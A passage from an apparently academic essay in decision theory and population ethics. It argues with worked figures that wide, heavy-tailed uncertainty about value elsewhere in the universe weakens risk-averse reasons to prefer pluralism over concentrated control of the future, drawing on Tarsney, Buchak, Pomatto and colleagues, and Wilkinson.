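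At a scale of 10, the left side falls to 0.993 and concentrated control dominates. The chance of a total below −20 is now 6.52% under concentrated control and 6.57% under pluralism. The difference is tiny, but concentrated control also does better at every other threshold, so anyone who respects dominance must reject pluralism.

The switch comes at a scale of about 2.77, or a standard deviation of 3.9 best local futures. Other distributions give similar figures. A logistic background, which is bell-shaped but has exponential tails, needs a standard deviation of about 5.0. A Cauchy background is wide enough if its middle half spans 5.5 best local futures, and a narrower one may be too.

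These thresholds depend heavily on how bad the worst local future is. Suppose concentrated control yields 1 with probability 0.9 and −5 with probability 0.1. Its expected value is still 0.4, but the Laplace scale at which it dominates rises from 2.77 to about 17.7. If a bad dictatorship could be many times worse than the best future is good, the background uncertainty would probably have to be much wider for concentrated control to dominate.

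First-order dominance has to satisfy people who enjoy risk as well as those who are averse to it. Mu and colleagues prove a separate theorem for risk-averse agents only, which requires less uncertainty with some backgrounds but exactly the same amount with a Laplace background. But particular agents may switch much sooner. For example, the agent with r(p) = p² already prefers concentrated control at a Laplace scale of about 1.25.

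### The price of safety

How much expected value can an agent give up for safety without choosing a dominated option? With a Laplace background, the answer is the amount that an agent with constant absolute risk aversion a = 1/s would give up if there were no background at all. When s is large, this is approximately

variance / (2s),

where the variance is that of the gamble's local value. Concentrated control has a variance of 0.6 × 1² + 0.4 × (−0.5)² − 0.4² = 0.54, so the price of safety is about 0.27/s. Pluralism costs 0.1 in expected value. The approximation therefore puts the switch at a scale of 2.7, close to the exact figure of 2.77.

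| Scale of the Laplace background | Most expected value an agent may give up for safety |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 |
| 2.77 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.027 |
| 100 | 0.0027 |
| 1,000 | 0.00027 |

When the background uncertainty has a scale of 100, an agent may still choose a perfectly safe form of pluralism if it is worth at least 0.3973, but not if it is worth 0.39. The approximation is inaccurate for narrow backgrounds. At a scale of 0.1, it implies that an agent may give up as much as 2.7 in expected value for safety. That is impossible, because no agent who respects dominance would accept a sure value below the gamble's worst outcome. The true maximum is about 0.81.

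A similar limit holds without the stipulated probabilities. If the best and worst possible local futures are w units apart, an agent may give up no more than w²/(8s) for safety, whatever the chances of each outcome. This follows from Hoeffding's lemma, a standard result in probability theory. With local futures between −1 and 1, the limit is 1/(2s), which at a scale of 100 is 0.5% of the best local future. If the worst future is −10, the limit is about 15/s, or 15% of the best local future at the same scale. Because the range is squared, beliefs about the worst case affect the limit more than almost anything else in the calculation.

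### Thin tails separate the two kinds of risk aversion

If background value has a normal distribution, concentrated control never quite dominates, however large the standard deviation. Whether an agent still has reason to choose pluralism then depends on their kind of risk aversion.

Take an agent with constant absolute risk aversion. If X is local value and B is background value, the agent's expected utility is

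−E[exp(−a(X + B))] = −E[exp(−aX)] × E[exp(−aB)].

The expectation splits into two factors because X and B are independent. The second factor is the same for both options, so it can't affect which one the agent prefers. An agent with a = 1, who prefers pluralism when there is no background, will still prefer it whether the background's standard deviation is 10 or 10 million.

The agent with r(p) = p² behaves very differently. It values an option at the average of the worse of two independent draws. Without a background, the worse draw is usually the one in which the controllers did badly, so concentrated control is worth only 0.04. With a wide background, the worse draw is usually the one with less value elsewhere in the universe. Because that value is independent of how the controllers do, the local outcome in the worse draw is close to a random sample of local outcomes, and concentrated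 control is worth almost its full average of 0.4, relative to the same background. The agent switches to concentrated control when the background's standard deviation reaches about 1.46.

The table shows the most expected value that each agent would give up to avoid the risks of concentrated control.

| Standard deviation of the normal background | Agent with r(p) = p² | Agent with constant absolute risk aversion, a = 1 |
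|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.015 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 0.0015 | 0.27 |

The agent with r(p) = p² is the more cautious of the two when there is no background uncertainty, but when the background has a standard deviation of 10, it gives up less than a tenth as much for safety as the other agent.

The difference comes from how each theory treats small risks. With a smooth utility function, the penalty for a risk is roughly proportional to its variance, so halving the size of a gamble cuts the penalty to a quarter. With a convex risk function, halving the gamble only halves the penalty, because any departure from certainty matters. But if the background is uncertain, the outcome is uncertain even without the gamble, so taking the gamble is no longer a departure from certainty. Other theories that give special weight to certainty or to a reference point face the same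 difficulty. Mu and colleagues calculate what an agent would do under cumulative prospect theory, a theory of how people actually choose, with standard parameters that make losses count more than twice as much as gains. The agent accepts a coin flip to win $11 or lose $10 once there is a normally distributed background risk with a standard deviation of $44.

A planner's other gambles can serve as the background for each gamble, just as value in distant galaxies can. Stefánsson, in *Longtermism and social risk-taking*, considers a government planner who has the risk function p² and faces many independent gambles, each equally likely to add two units of wellbeing or remove one. Alone, each gamble is worth −1 + 0.25 × 3 = −0.25, so the planner refuses it. A hundred of them together have an expected benefit of 50 units and only a 0.04% chance of doing harm overall, so the planner should accept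 the bundle. If the planner has already accepted 99, the hundredth adds about 0.46 to the value of the bundle, nearly its full expected value of 0.5.

### How much protection do thin tails give?

The agent with a = 1 still prefers pluralism under any normally distributed background, but this preference depends on extremely unlikely events. Exponential utility gives losses more weight as the total falls. With a normal background, the agent's evaluation therefore depends mostly on totals around a × σ standard deviations below the average, where σ is the background's standard deviation. If a = 1 and σ = 10, those totals are around ten standard deviations below the average, and the chance of background value being that low is less than one in 10²³.

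Thin tails do much less to protect the risk aversion of an agent who doesn't care about differences among such remote catastrophes. Mu and colleagues prove a version of their theorem for people with limited liability, whose wealth can't fall below some floor. The same mathematics applies to someone who regards every total below a certain level as equally bad. Suppose that level is five standard deviations below the average, so background value has only about a three in ten million chance of falling below it. A normal background with a standard deviation of about 14 best local futures is then enough to make concentrated control dominant. If the level is ten standard deviations below the average, a standard deviation of about 28 is enough.

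So the shape of the far tails matters mostly to agents who care intensely about them. An agent can care that much, but an attitude that seemed moderate when only local value counted (with a = 1, an agent values concentrated control at 0.13 when its average is 0.4) becomes more extreme as the background widens, because the agent's choice depends on increasingly unlikely disasters.

### Can Buchak's theory live with background risk?

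Economists and philosophers noticed the problem with risk functions before anyone applied it to value across the universe. Quiggin (2003), in *Background risk in generalized expected utility theory*, showed that independent risks are complementary for a wide range of risk-averse preferences outside expected utility theory, meaning that bearing one risk makes an agent more willing to take on another.

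This assumes that the agent combines the gamble and the background into a single lottery. An agent could instead apply the risk function in two stages, first to local value at each possible level of background value and then to the background. In the running example, a two-stage agent with r(p) = p² would always compare 0.04 with 0.3, so it would choose pluralism however wide the background was. But with a Laplace background of scale 10, pluralism is a dominated option. The two-stage method keeps the agent's caution by giving up the principle that only the probabilities of final totals matter.

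Buchak's theory doesn't allow this method, because it applies the risk function to final outcomes, which must include everything the agent cares about. Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, explain why the level of detail matters. Take a gamble with equal chances of 0, 1 and 2, and an agent with r(p) = p². The gamble is worth 5/9. If the agent first combines the two lower outcomes into one, valued at its own risk-weighted utility of 1/4, the gamble's value falls to 4/9. Expected utility theory gives the same value either way, so its users can safely leave out details that users of Buchak's theory must include.

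Thoma and Weisberg then return to the Allais paradox. Illness or a lawsuit could still ruin a millionaire's life, so they replace each prize with a normal distribution of how well life might go. Winning nothing, 1 million and 5 million dollars have average utilities of 0, 1 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. The agent with r(p) = p² now values the "safe" million at 0.887 and the gamble at 0.900, so the agent takes the gamble and no longer has the Allais preferences. No other risk function of the form pᵏ restores them, because any k high enough to make the agent prefer the million in the first choice also makes the agent prefer the safer option in the second.

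A smaller standard deviation does allow the usual preferences. At 0.1, they hold for values of k from 2.05 to almost 2.9. But a person with that little uncertainty would be almost certain that life with an extra million dollars would turn out better than they could have expected without it. Thoma and Weisberg also think that r(p) = p² is already extremely risk-averse. Someone with that risk function and utility proportional to money would turn down an even chance of winning $299 or losing $100.

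Buchak (2017), in *Replies to Commentators*, offers two answers. The first is that normal distributions are the wrong shape. A million dollars protects its owner from the worst misfortunes, so life with the money will probably be very good, with a long tail of less good possibilities, while life without it will probably be fine, with a long tail of better ones. If the distributions are skewed in this way, and the utilities of 1 million and 5 million dollars are closer together, an agent with r(p) = p² has the Allais preferences again. Buchak sets the scale parameter of these curves at 0.17, but skewing a normal curve reduces its standard deviation, which here is only about 0.106, hardly more than the figure Thoma and Weisberg considered too small.

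Even if this answer works for money, it doesn't help with choosing who controls the future. The answer depends on the prize changing the other risks a person faces, but background value is by definition whatever the choice leaves unchanged.

Buchak's second answer is that people who consider the Allais paradox are imagining an idealised choice in which a million dollars really is a sure good. The theory explains why their reasoning makes sense in that case, but Buchak says they are misapplying the reasoning if they actually face a more complicated choice. This may be an adequate defence of the theory, but it doesn't help someone who judges outcomes by total value. They face the complicated choice, and can't defend pluralism by imagining that it guarantees a particular total.

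### When uncertainty makes people more cautious

Within expected utility theory, background uncertainty can also strengthen the case for safety. In *Risk Vulnerability and the Tempering Effect of Background Risk*, Gollier and Pratt (1996) call a utility function risk vulnerable if adding an unfair risk to someone's wealth always makes them more averse to other independent risks. For a person with such a utility function, adding an independent, unfair risk never makes an undesirable gamble desirable. Gollier and Pratt consider this property natural, and it fits the common view that people with insecure jobs should be more careful with their savings.

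An agent who faces background risk acts on a weighted average of their risk aversion at all the totals that might result. Totals at which extra value matters more to the agent get more weight, and for a risk-averse agent those are the low totals. So an agent who becomes much more cautious as the total falls will play safer when the background risk is greater.

For example, suppose an agent has the utility function

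u(x) = −exp(−0.1x) − 0.01 × exp(−x).

The first term represents mild risk aversion. The second represents much stronger risk aversion and matters mainly when totals are low. When background value is known to be 0, this agent chooses concentrated control. When background value is normally distributed around 0, the second term matters more as the standard deviation grows, and the agent switches to pluralism once the standard deviation passes about 1.8. A background of almost the same size pushes the agent with r(p) = p² towards concentrated control.

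This seems to contradict the dominance results, which imply that if a wide Laplace background makes concentrated control dominant, every agent with an increasing utility function should prefer it, including agents with risk vulnerability. Mu and colleagues explain how both can be true for agents with constant absolute risk aversion. When a Laplace background has scale s, any such agent whose a is at least 1/s has an expected utility of minus infinity whichever option they choose. The probability of terrible totals falls exponentially, but their disutility grows at least as fast.

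In the running example, the agents with constant absolute risk aversion who prefer pluralism are those whose coefficient a is above about 0.36. Concentrated control becomes dominant when the background's scale reaches 2.77, which is 1/0.36. So once the background is wide enough for dominance, all these agents have infinitely negative expected utility for both options. A similar argument covers agents with risk vulnerability. Shifting the background up or down doesn't affect dominance, so we can always choose an unfair one. An agent who would refuse a gamble without that background must also refuse it with the background, provided their expected utilities with the background are finite. The gamble can therefore be dominant only if those expected utilities are infinite or undefined.

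Background uncertainty makes expected utility theory unable to guide these agents, so dominance settles the choice even though they are no less cautious than before. A supporter of pluralism might ignore the infinite factor that both options share and compare only the local parts. That would restore the preference for pluralism, but the agent would be choosing the option that is less likely to reach any given total.

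A result by Pomatto and colleagues shows how general this conflict is. Suppose an agent assigns a finite sure equivalent to every gamble whose average, variance and higher moments are finite. Suppose also that the sure equivalent of two independent gambles together is the sum of their separate sure equivalents, so that independent background risk never affects a choice. If the agent also respects first-order dominance, the sure equivalent of every gamble must be its expected value, so the agent cannot be risk-averse.

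Pomatto and colleagues show that one other family of rules is possible if the agent only has to dislike spread around a given average and doesn't have to respect first-order dominance. Under these rules, the agent values a gamble at its expected value minus a constant multiple of its variance. Background value would never change this agent's choices, but those choices would sometimes be very strange. A free ticket with a 10% chance of winning 10 units has an expected value of 1 and a variance of 9. If the constant is 1, the agent values the ticket at −8 and would accept a certain loss to avoid receiving it.

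### Equal averages

Risk aversion still matters when two options have the same expected value. Suppose that pluralism yields 0.4 for sure and concentrated control yields 0.4 on average. No independent background with a finite average can then make either option first-order dominate the other. Whatever the background value is, concentrated control adds spread around the same average. An expected utility maximiser with a strictly concave utility function therefore prefers pluralism with any background for which the expected utilities are finite. The same is true of an agent with r(p) = p² who values each unit equally. The preference weakens as the background widens but does not reverse.

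When both options are risky, the one with the lower variance can have the worse worst case. Suppose pluralism yields 0.5 with probability 0.95 and −1.5 with probability 0.05. Its average is 0.4. Its variance is 0.19, while that of concentrated control is 0.54. When only local value counts, a very cautious agent might prefer concentrated control because its worst outcome is −0.5. An agent with constant absolute risk aversion of 3, for instance, would choose it.

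The second main theorem in Pomatto and colleagues' paper covers such cases. If two gambles have the same average and finite but different variances, there is an independent background that makes the gamble with the lower variance second-order dominate the other. Second-order dominance means that every expected utility maximiser with an increasing, concave utility function finds the option at least as good, provided the expected utilities are well defined. With a suitable background, then, risk-averse agents no longer disagree about whether the worst case matters more than the overall spread. They choose the option with the lower variance, which in this example is pluralism. (The agent with a = 3 is no counterexample, because the required background gives that agent infinitely negative expected utilities.)

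Risk aversion may therefore still decide between two options, but only when their expected values are very nearly equal. With a Laplace background of scale 1,000, an agent may choose a safe form of pluralism over the running example's concentrated control only if the difference in expected value is below about 0.00027. Being unsure which option is better on average isn't enough, because an agent who gives precise probabilities to the possibilities must include that uncertainty in the expected values, and these will rarely be so close.

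### When one person has little influence

Most people who take a side on who should control the future have only a minute chance of affecting the outcome, but this doesn't change which controllers they should favour. Suppose someone can support either concentrated control or pluralism, and their support has a one-in-a-million chance of being decisive. Otherwise, the same thing happens whichever side they support. The difference between the two choices in the chance of reaching any given total is then exactly a millionth of the difference between concentrated control and pluralism. Scaling the differences down doesn't change their signs, so if concentrated control dominates pluralism, supporting concentrated control dominates supporting pluralism.

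Choosing between a tiny chance of influencing the future and a sure benefit nearby is another matter, because the sure benefit isn't diluted. Suppose the alternatives are a sure good of size g and a probability p of a prize of size A, with nothing otherwise. With a Laplace background, the long shot dominates if

p ≥ (1 − exp(−g/s)) / (1 − exp(−A/s)).

When the prize is small compared with the scale, this is close to the expected-value rule, p ≥ g/A. When the prize is much larger than the scale, the denominator is almost 1, so the threshold is about g/s, as in the earlier rule of thumb.

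Tarsney applies this limit to a choice between saving one life for certain and trying to prevent a catastrophe that would destroy humanity's future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has estimated that this future might contain the equivalent of 10⁵² lives. If the scale is a billion lives, which Tarsney considers conservative, the threshold is around one in a billion. An agent could then save the one life rather than take a 10⁻³⁰ chance of preventing the catastrophe, even though the expected benefit of taking that chance would be 10²² lives.

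This limit on long shots is attractive, but an agent can't rely on it while also using dominance to choose concentrated control. If the best local future is worth 10⁵² lives, a Laplace background needs a scale of 2.77 × 10⁵² lives to make concentrated control dominant in the running example, so a scale of a billion lives is much too small. At the larger scale, the formula above gives a threshold probability of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵² for giving up one sure life, only 19% higher than an expected-value maximiser's. An agent with that much uncertainty would have to let someone die for a 10⁻⁵¹ chance of securing the best local future instead of an empty one.

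## How uncertain are we about the value in the rest of the universe?

If the best local future is worth 10⁵² lives, concentrated control does not dominate pluralism in the running example at Tarsney's conservative scale of a billion lives, which is about 43 orders of magnitude too small.

Uncertainty about life on Earth is too small to cancel risk-averse reasons for sharing control. Roughly 10¹¹ humans have ever lived, and perhaps 10²¹ vertebrates. Adding animals on other planets probably wouldn't be enough either. Even if each of 10²⁴ stars in the observable universe (a generous count) had a planet with as many vertebrates as Earth has ever had, the total would be 10⁴⁵ lives, a ten-millionth of the number in the best local future. Large enough uncertainty has to come from other civilisations that could grow as large as ours, or from a universe enormously bigger than the part we can see.

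### How much lies beyond our reach

The expansion of the universe is speeding up, so most galaxies we can see are too far away for anything leaving Earth to reach. Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts the limit at about 16.5 billion light years. The region within that limit has around 20 billion galaxies and makes up about 4.5% of the observable universe, whose radius is about 46 billion light years. The part we can see but can't reach is therefore more than twenty times as large as the part our descendants could influence.

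Nobody knows how far the universe extends beyond what we can see. If it has the simplest shape, it is finite only if space curves back on itself like the surface of a sphere, and the weaker the curvature, the bigger the universe. Tarsney cites a 2011 analysis by Vardanyan and colleagues, which found with 99% confidence that the universe is at least 251 Hubble volumes in size. (A Hubble volume is a sphere extending to the distance at which galaxies recede at the speed of light.) Tarsney converts this to about 7.7 times the observable universe, or around 170 regions the size of ours.

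Later measurements raise the minimum. *Planck 2018 results* combines data on the oldest light in the universe with surveys of galaxies and reports a curvature parameter of 0.001 ± 0.002, where zero means flat and negative means closed. A universe two standard deviations below the central estimate would be closed and have more than 800 times the volume of the observable universe, or about 19,000 regions the size of ours. This bound and the earlier one rest on different statistical methods, so better data may not explain the whole increase. Results published in 2025 by DESI, a survey that maps millions of galaxies, lean slightly towards open curvature when combined with data on the oldest light. An open universe with the simplest shape would be infinite.

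There is no known upper limit on the size of the universe. In many models of inflation, the rapid expansion thought to have followed the Big Bang, if the whole universe were shrunk to the size of the Earth, the part we can see would be smaller than a grain of sand.

If those regions are inhabited, the required width is easy to reach. Suppose each contains one civilisation, whose value has a standard deviation of about 0.73, the same as that of concentrated control in the running example. If the civilisations succeed or fail independently, the standard deviation of their total value grows with the square root of their number. About 28 civilisations bring it to 3.9 best local futures, the figure required for a Laplace background, and 19,000 bring it to about 100. Anything that made civilisations tend to succeed or fail together would increase it further, though it might also link their success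 to ours.

But wide uncertainty isn't enough for dominance. If we knew the number of civilisations, and each had a worst possible outcome, there would be a worst possible total, which would rule dominance out. The heavy tails that dominance needs must come from not knowing how much is out there, or how bad it might be.

### Reasons to expect heavy tails

One reason is that thin tails require an agent to be strangely confident about the relative probabilities of extreme values. Far enough out in a normal distribution, the agent would have to consider some total around minus 19 trillion vastly more probable than a total one unit lower. Tarsney points out that we have no evidence that could support such a distinction, and that we should, if anything, be less confident in these comparisons as the totals become more extreme.

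This seems right about the far tails, but it doesn't show how wide the distribution is. An agent who thought each total a thousand times as probable as the next one down would have exponential tails with a scale of only about 0.14 units. The choice of unit also matters. If one unit is the value of the best local future, totals of −1,000 and −1,001 are hard to tell apart, but totals of 0 and 1 might differ by an entire flourishing civilisation. Evidence about whether other civilisations exist could reasonably make a total of 0 much more probable than a total of 1, or the reverse.

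Tarsney also builds a rough model of the background. The number of beings who matter morally is the product of five factors:

- the number of galaxies
- the average number of stars that will ever exist in each galaxy
- the number of populations of such beings per star
- the number of generations each population lasts
- the number of individuals in each generation

Multiplying the result by average welfare gives total welfare. This resembles the Drake equation, which astronomers use to estimate the number of detectable civilisations in our galaxy. Physics seems to limit how long a population can last and how large it can grow, but not the number of galaxies, so Tarsney looks for the heavy tail in that number.

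A probability distribution for the size of the universe needs a prior, meaning probabilities assigned before looking at the data. Vardanyan and colleagues proposed what they call the astronomer's prior, which treats every amount of curvature between 0 and a fixed maximum as equally likely if the universe is finite. The radius of curvature, R, is proportional to 1 divided by the square root of the amount of curvature. The chance that R exceeds some value r is therefore proportional to 1/r². Volume is proportional to R³, so the chance that the volume exceeds v is proportional to v to the power −2/3, and the probability density of volume V falls as

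V^(−5/3).

This decline is very slow. A universe at least a thousand times bigger is only a hundred times less probable, whereas it would be almost impossible with an exponential tail. Observations have ruled out strong curvature, but they can't distinguish between amounts smaller than about one part in 10,000, so they don't change the far tail. A prior that gives every order of magnitude of curvature equal probability has an even heavier tail.

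Tarsney needs two more assumptions to get from volume to value. First, large universes must not be so much emptier than small ones that their extra size makes no difference. Second, average welfare must have some chance of being positive and some chance of being negative. Total value then has a heavy tail in each direction. In the running example, a density that falls as the power −5/3 is flat enough to satisfy Tarsney's sufficient condition wherever total value, positive or negative, is more than about 8.5 times as large as the value of the best local future. Any obstacle to dominance therefore lies near the middle of the distribution.

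Tarsney's simplest argument is that an agent who is unsure which distribution is correct should average the candidates, weighted by their credence in each. Far enough out, the distribution with the heaviest tail supplies nearly all of the average's remaining probability, so any positive credence in an exponential or heavier tail gives the average such a tail. An opponent would have to give zero credence to every distribution with such a tail.

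Giving some credence to a heavy-tailed distribution may not be enough to produce dominance. Suppose an agent is almost sure that background value is normal with a standard deviation of 10 best local futures, but gives some credence to a Laplace distribution with a scale of 100. In the running example, concentrated control then dominates if that credence is above about one in 2,000. If the credence is one in a million, concentrated control makes totals around 38 below the average more likely than pluralism does. The increase is less than one in five million, but it is enough to prevent strict dominance. If the Laplace distribution has a scale of 10,000, the required credence rises to about 3%, because a wider distribution adds less probability at any particular total.

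### Is anyone else out there?

All of this assumes that the rest of the universe contains something of value or disvalue. Estimates of how common civilisations are differ by so many orders of magnitude that a single best guess is of little use. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) replaces the single guesses in the Drake equation with probability distributions that reflect what scientists know. A few optimistic possibilities can make the average number of civilisations large even when the most likely number is zero. The paper estimates a 53% to 99.6% chance that we are alone in our galaxy, and 39% to 85% that we are alone in the observable universe.

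Robin Hanson and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, try to explain why humans appeared so early in the universe's history. If intelligent life requires several very unlikely evolutionary steps, most of it should appear much later than we did, on planets around long-lived stars. They suppose that expanding civilisations will eventually fill the universe and prevent latecomers from evolving. They estimate that such civilisations already control 40% to 50% of the universe's volume, and that each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies.

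That picture would make the range of possible background value wide and the local stakes smaller. Our descendants would get at most a small fraction of the 20 billion galaxies they could otherwise reach, while a region the size of the observable universe would have room for between 15,000 and 4 million civilisations. But some of the value nearby would no longer count as background, because if whoever controlled our future left a galaxy empty, someone else might take it, so what happened there would depend on the choice.

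Mills and colleagues (2025) dispute the assumption about unlikely steps. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, they argue that major evolutionary transitions may have had to wait until Earth had the right conditions, such as enough oxygen, and may not have been especially improbable after that. If so, intelligent life could be fairly common.

Evidence about whether other civilisations are good or bad is weaker still, because we know of only one, and it is debatable whether life on Earth has so far contained more happiness than suffering. Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, thinks civilisations are more likely to try to make their descendants happy than miserable, and more likely to succeed than fail. That would make a good universe more probable than a bad one, but it wouldn't remove the lower tail. If an agent has only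 1% credence that value elsewhere is negative on balance, the lower tail has less probability but falls off at the same proportional rate, and Tarsney's condition depends on that rate. An agent who was certain that value elsewhere couldn't be negative would have no lower tail, and concentrated control could not dominate.

### What if we are alone?

If there are no other civilisations, background value is nearly known. Some uncertainty about Earth's past and about animals elsewhere would remain, but as we have seen, this is small compared with the long-term future. Suppose an agent has credence q that there are no other civilisations. In that case, background value is 0. Otherwise, the agent's probability distribution over background value is very wide and centred on 0.

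Even a small credence that we are alone can block strict dominance. If we are alone, pluralism is certain to reach a total of 0.3, while concentrated control has only a 60% chance of doing so. Concentrated control can compensate with its advantage in the populated case, but that advantage is tiny at any particular total. With a Laplace background of scale 10, a credence above about 0.8% in being alone is enough to block dominance. At a scale of 100, the threshold is lower, about 0.12%, because concentrated control's advantage shrinks as the background widens.

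Failure of strict dominance doesn't mean that risk-averse agents should choose pluralism. Take the agent with r(p) = p², who looks at the worse of two independent draws. If either draw comes from the populated case, background value almost always decides which is worse, so concentrated control is worth close to its full average of 0.4 and pluralism 0.3, relative to the same background. Only when both draws come from the "alone" case, which has probability q², does local risk matter. Concentrated control is then worth 0.04 and pluralism still 0.3. The overall advantage of concentrated control is

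(1 − q²) × 0.1 + q² × (0.04 − 0.3) = 0.1 − 0.36q².

| Credence that we are alone | Advantage of concentrated control |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10 |
| 25% | 0.08 |
| 50% | 0.01 |
| 75% | −0.10 |
| 100% | −0.26 |

The agent switches to pluralism when q exceeds about 0.53. This threshold depends on the agent's risk aversion. If the "alone" total sits in the middle of the wide distribution, the threshold is about 0.72 for r(p) = p^1.5 and about 0.46 for r(p) = p^2.5.

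Agents with constant absolute risk aversion face a harder problem. Suppose that a = 1 and the populated case has a Laplace background of scale 10. Any nonzero chance of the populated case then makes the expected utility of both options minus infinity. Dominance could previously settle the choice for such an agent, but it can't when the agent has a 1% credence in being alone, so neither expected utility nor dominance gives an answer.

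Sandberg, Drexler and Ord's estimates would put q on either side of 0.53, but they cover only the observable universe, and background value includes everything beyond it. A moderately larger universe can make little difference. Suppose the expected number of other civilisations in a region the size of the observable universe could be anything from 10⁻⁶⁰ to 10²⁰, with every order of magnitude equally likely. The chance that this region has none is about 75%. In a universe a thousand times larger, the chance that there are none anywhere falls only to about 71%, because if civilisations are rare enough, even a thousand times as many galaxies will probably contain none.

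Some models of inflation imply a universe so large that civilisations would almost certainly exist elsewhere even if they were fantastically rare. Physicist Don Page extrapolated from one such model, without fully endorsing the result, to a minimum size so large that even its number of digits has about 10¹²² digits. An agent with 50% credence in universes of that kind, and 70% credence in being alone otherwise, has an overall credence in being alone, q, of 0.35. Concentrated control then keeps an advantage of about 0.056. The case for pluralism based on being alone therefore depends on cosmology as much as on biology, and someone who takes these models seriously will find it hard to have a q above the threshold.

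### If the universe is infinite

An infinite universe could undermine the comparison altogether, although an even larger universe might seem to help the case for concentrated control further. An infinite universe with life scattered through it presumably contains infinitely much good and infinitely much bad, so it has no ordinary total value that our choices could raise or lower. Tarsney calls this the most serious objection to the argument for heavy tails. One part of the reply is an assumption that the correct theory of value can usefully compare infinite worlds. The other is that infinite worlds cause even more trouble for expected value.

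Dominance can handle some simple cases. Suppose an option has a 45% chance of an infinitely good world, a 45% chance of an infinitely bad one, and a 10% chance of a finite world worth 10. A second option has the same chances, but its finite world is worth 11. Neither option has a defined expected value, but the second dominates the first. In general, if a choice can't change the probabilities of the infinite outcomes, Tarsney recommends ignoring them and choosing as if the world were finite. The same holds if a world with infinite good and infinite bad counts as a level of value that can't be compared with any other.

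Tarsney's larger proposal is that dominance should replace expected value altogether. Sempere (2022) calls this absurd in *Infinite Ethics 101*, but recommends dominance as a backup for cases where expected values fail. These examples require dominance only as a backup.

Ignoring infinite worlds can favor pluralism because it raises the credence that we are alone, which is possible only if the universe is finite (or infinite but otherwise empty). Suppose the agent with r(p) = p² thinks there is a 60% chance that the universe is infinite and well populated, a 25% chance that it is finite and we are alone, and a 15% chance that it is finite and others exist. If the agent follows Tarsney's advice and considers only the finite possibilities, the chance that we are alone rises from 25% to 62.5% (25/40), and the agent chooses pluralism.

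A theory of value might instead allow local improvements to matter in infinite worlds. For instance, it might say that if two infinite worlds are identical except that our region goes better in one, that one is better. This principle is appealing, but it can't make concentrated control dominant unless worlds with different backgrounds can also be compared. Suppose they can't, and consider an infinite world with a particular background in which our region is worth 0.3. Only worlds with the same background can be at least as good as this one. Given that background, pluralism is certain to produce a world at least as good as this one, while concentrated control has a 60% chance of doing so. The same is true for every other background, so being unsure which one is actual doesn't help concentrated control.

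Dominance under background uncertainty works because a good background can make up for a bad local outcome. Applying it to infinite worlds requires a theory that can put most of them in a single ranking, finely enough that a difference in one region can change a world's rank. Tarsney acknowledges that philosophers don't yet agree on even basic questions about how such a theory would work.

### When the expected value doesn't exist

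Even if the universe is finite, the expected value of what it contains can be undefined. Under the astronomer's prior, the expected volume is infinite, because the probability of larger volumes falls more slowly than the volumes grow. If value elsewhere might be good or bad, its expected value has an infinite positive part and an infinite negative part, which can't be added. Tarsney's theorems don't require background value to have an average (the Cauchy distribution has none), but someone who maximises expected total value needs one.

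Wilkinson argues that humanity's own future may have the same problem. The argument assumes that value is impartial, so it doesn't matter when or where a life occurs, and that the value of an outcome is the sum of the value in individual lives. A standard example of the problem is the Pasadena game, in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. If that takes n tosses, the payoff is 2ⁿ/n when n is odd and −2ⁿ/n when n is even. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives the series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 and so on, which can add up to any total depending on the order of the terms. Since the outcomes have no privileged order, the game has no expected value.

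A prospect with any positive probability of a Pasadena game has no expected value. One could therefore argue that the future's expected value is undefined just because someone might play the game one day. Wilkinson doesn't find this fully convincing, since we may know that the game is physically impossible, and prefers an argument about how civilisation might spread.

Suppose humanity survives into the very distant future and settles many places, which the expansion of the universe eventually separates so completely that a disaster in one can't affect the others. Each settlement has some chance per year of dying out, and at least as great a chance of founding another. Total value is proportional to the combined lifetimes of all the settlements, and the average year may be good or bad. Wilkinson represents the resulting uncertainty with a simpler distribution that has the same important features,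 called the Aquila game, whose density at value v is

p(v) = a / (b + |v|^(3/2)),

where a and b are positive constants. Its tails are even heavier than those of the astronomer's prior, and it has no expected value.

One can object that growth can't continue forever, or that some catastrophe might destroy every settlement at once. Wilkinson replies that we don't know either of these things for certain, and that any positive credence in the model is enough, because the overall prospect inherits its tails. Making a good future more likely than a bad one doesn't help either, since both tails remain infinite in expectation. Expected value then gives no reason to prefer any option to any other, even when one of them saves an extra life and otherwise leaves the future exactly as it was. (Dominance still favours saving the life.)

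One way to avoid the problem is to stop being neutral about risk. Wilkinson (2022), in *The unexpected value of the future*, describes this as a surprising argument for risk aversion. If each additional unit of gain adds less utility than the last, and each additional unit of loss subtracts less, extreme outcomes count for less and expected utility can be finite. In the Aquila game, taking the cube root of each gain or loss is enough to make it finite.

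This offers little to a supporter of pluralism, because it combines risk aversion about large gains with risk-seeking about large losses. In the running example, an agent who has this cube-root utility and knows the background value prefers pluralism only if that value is between about −0.3 and 1.6 times the value of the best local future. If the background value is higher, the agent's risk aversion is too weak to outweigh the higher expected value of concentrated control. If it is lower, the agent is usually risk-seeking, which also favors concentrated control.

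Wilkinson also doubts that this is a good reason to adopt an attitude to risk. Philosophers who defend risk aversion usually appeal to an agent's own preferences about how to pursue their ends, but under this argument everyone would have to adopt a particular attitude, even people who are neutral about risk. That attitude would also be based on the complicated prospects we happen to face, though arguably we should work it out from simple cases where our intuitions are clear. And there are strong independent arguments for risk neutrality in ethics, such as the economist John Harsanyi's theorem that, under certain conditions, social value must be a weighted sum of individual utilities.

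The 2026 version of the paper shows that risk neutrality can survive if one extends expected value theory. Let v(P) be the value that an option has probability P of falling below. An ordinary expected value is the area under this curve from P = 0 to P = 1. Invariant Value Theory leaves out an equal sliver of probability, ε, at each end, and asks what happens as the slivers shrink:

lim (ε → 0) ∫ v(P) dP, from P = ε to P = 1 − ε.

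The positive and negative tails of the Aquila game cancel at every step, so the game is worth 0. To compare two options whose values don't converge, the extended theory applies the same procedure to the difference between their curves. The theory agrees with expected value theory wherever expected values exist. Its main drawback is that it violates Independence, the principle that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, should never change which is better.

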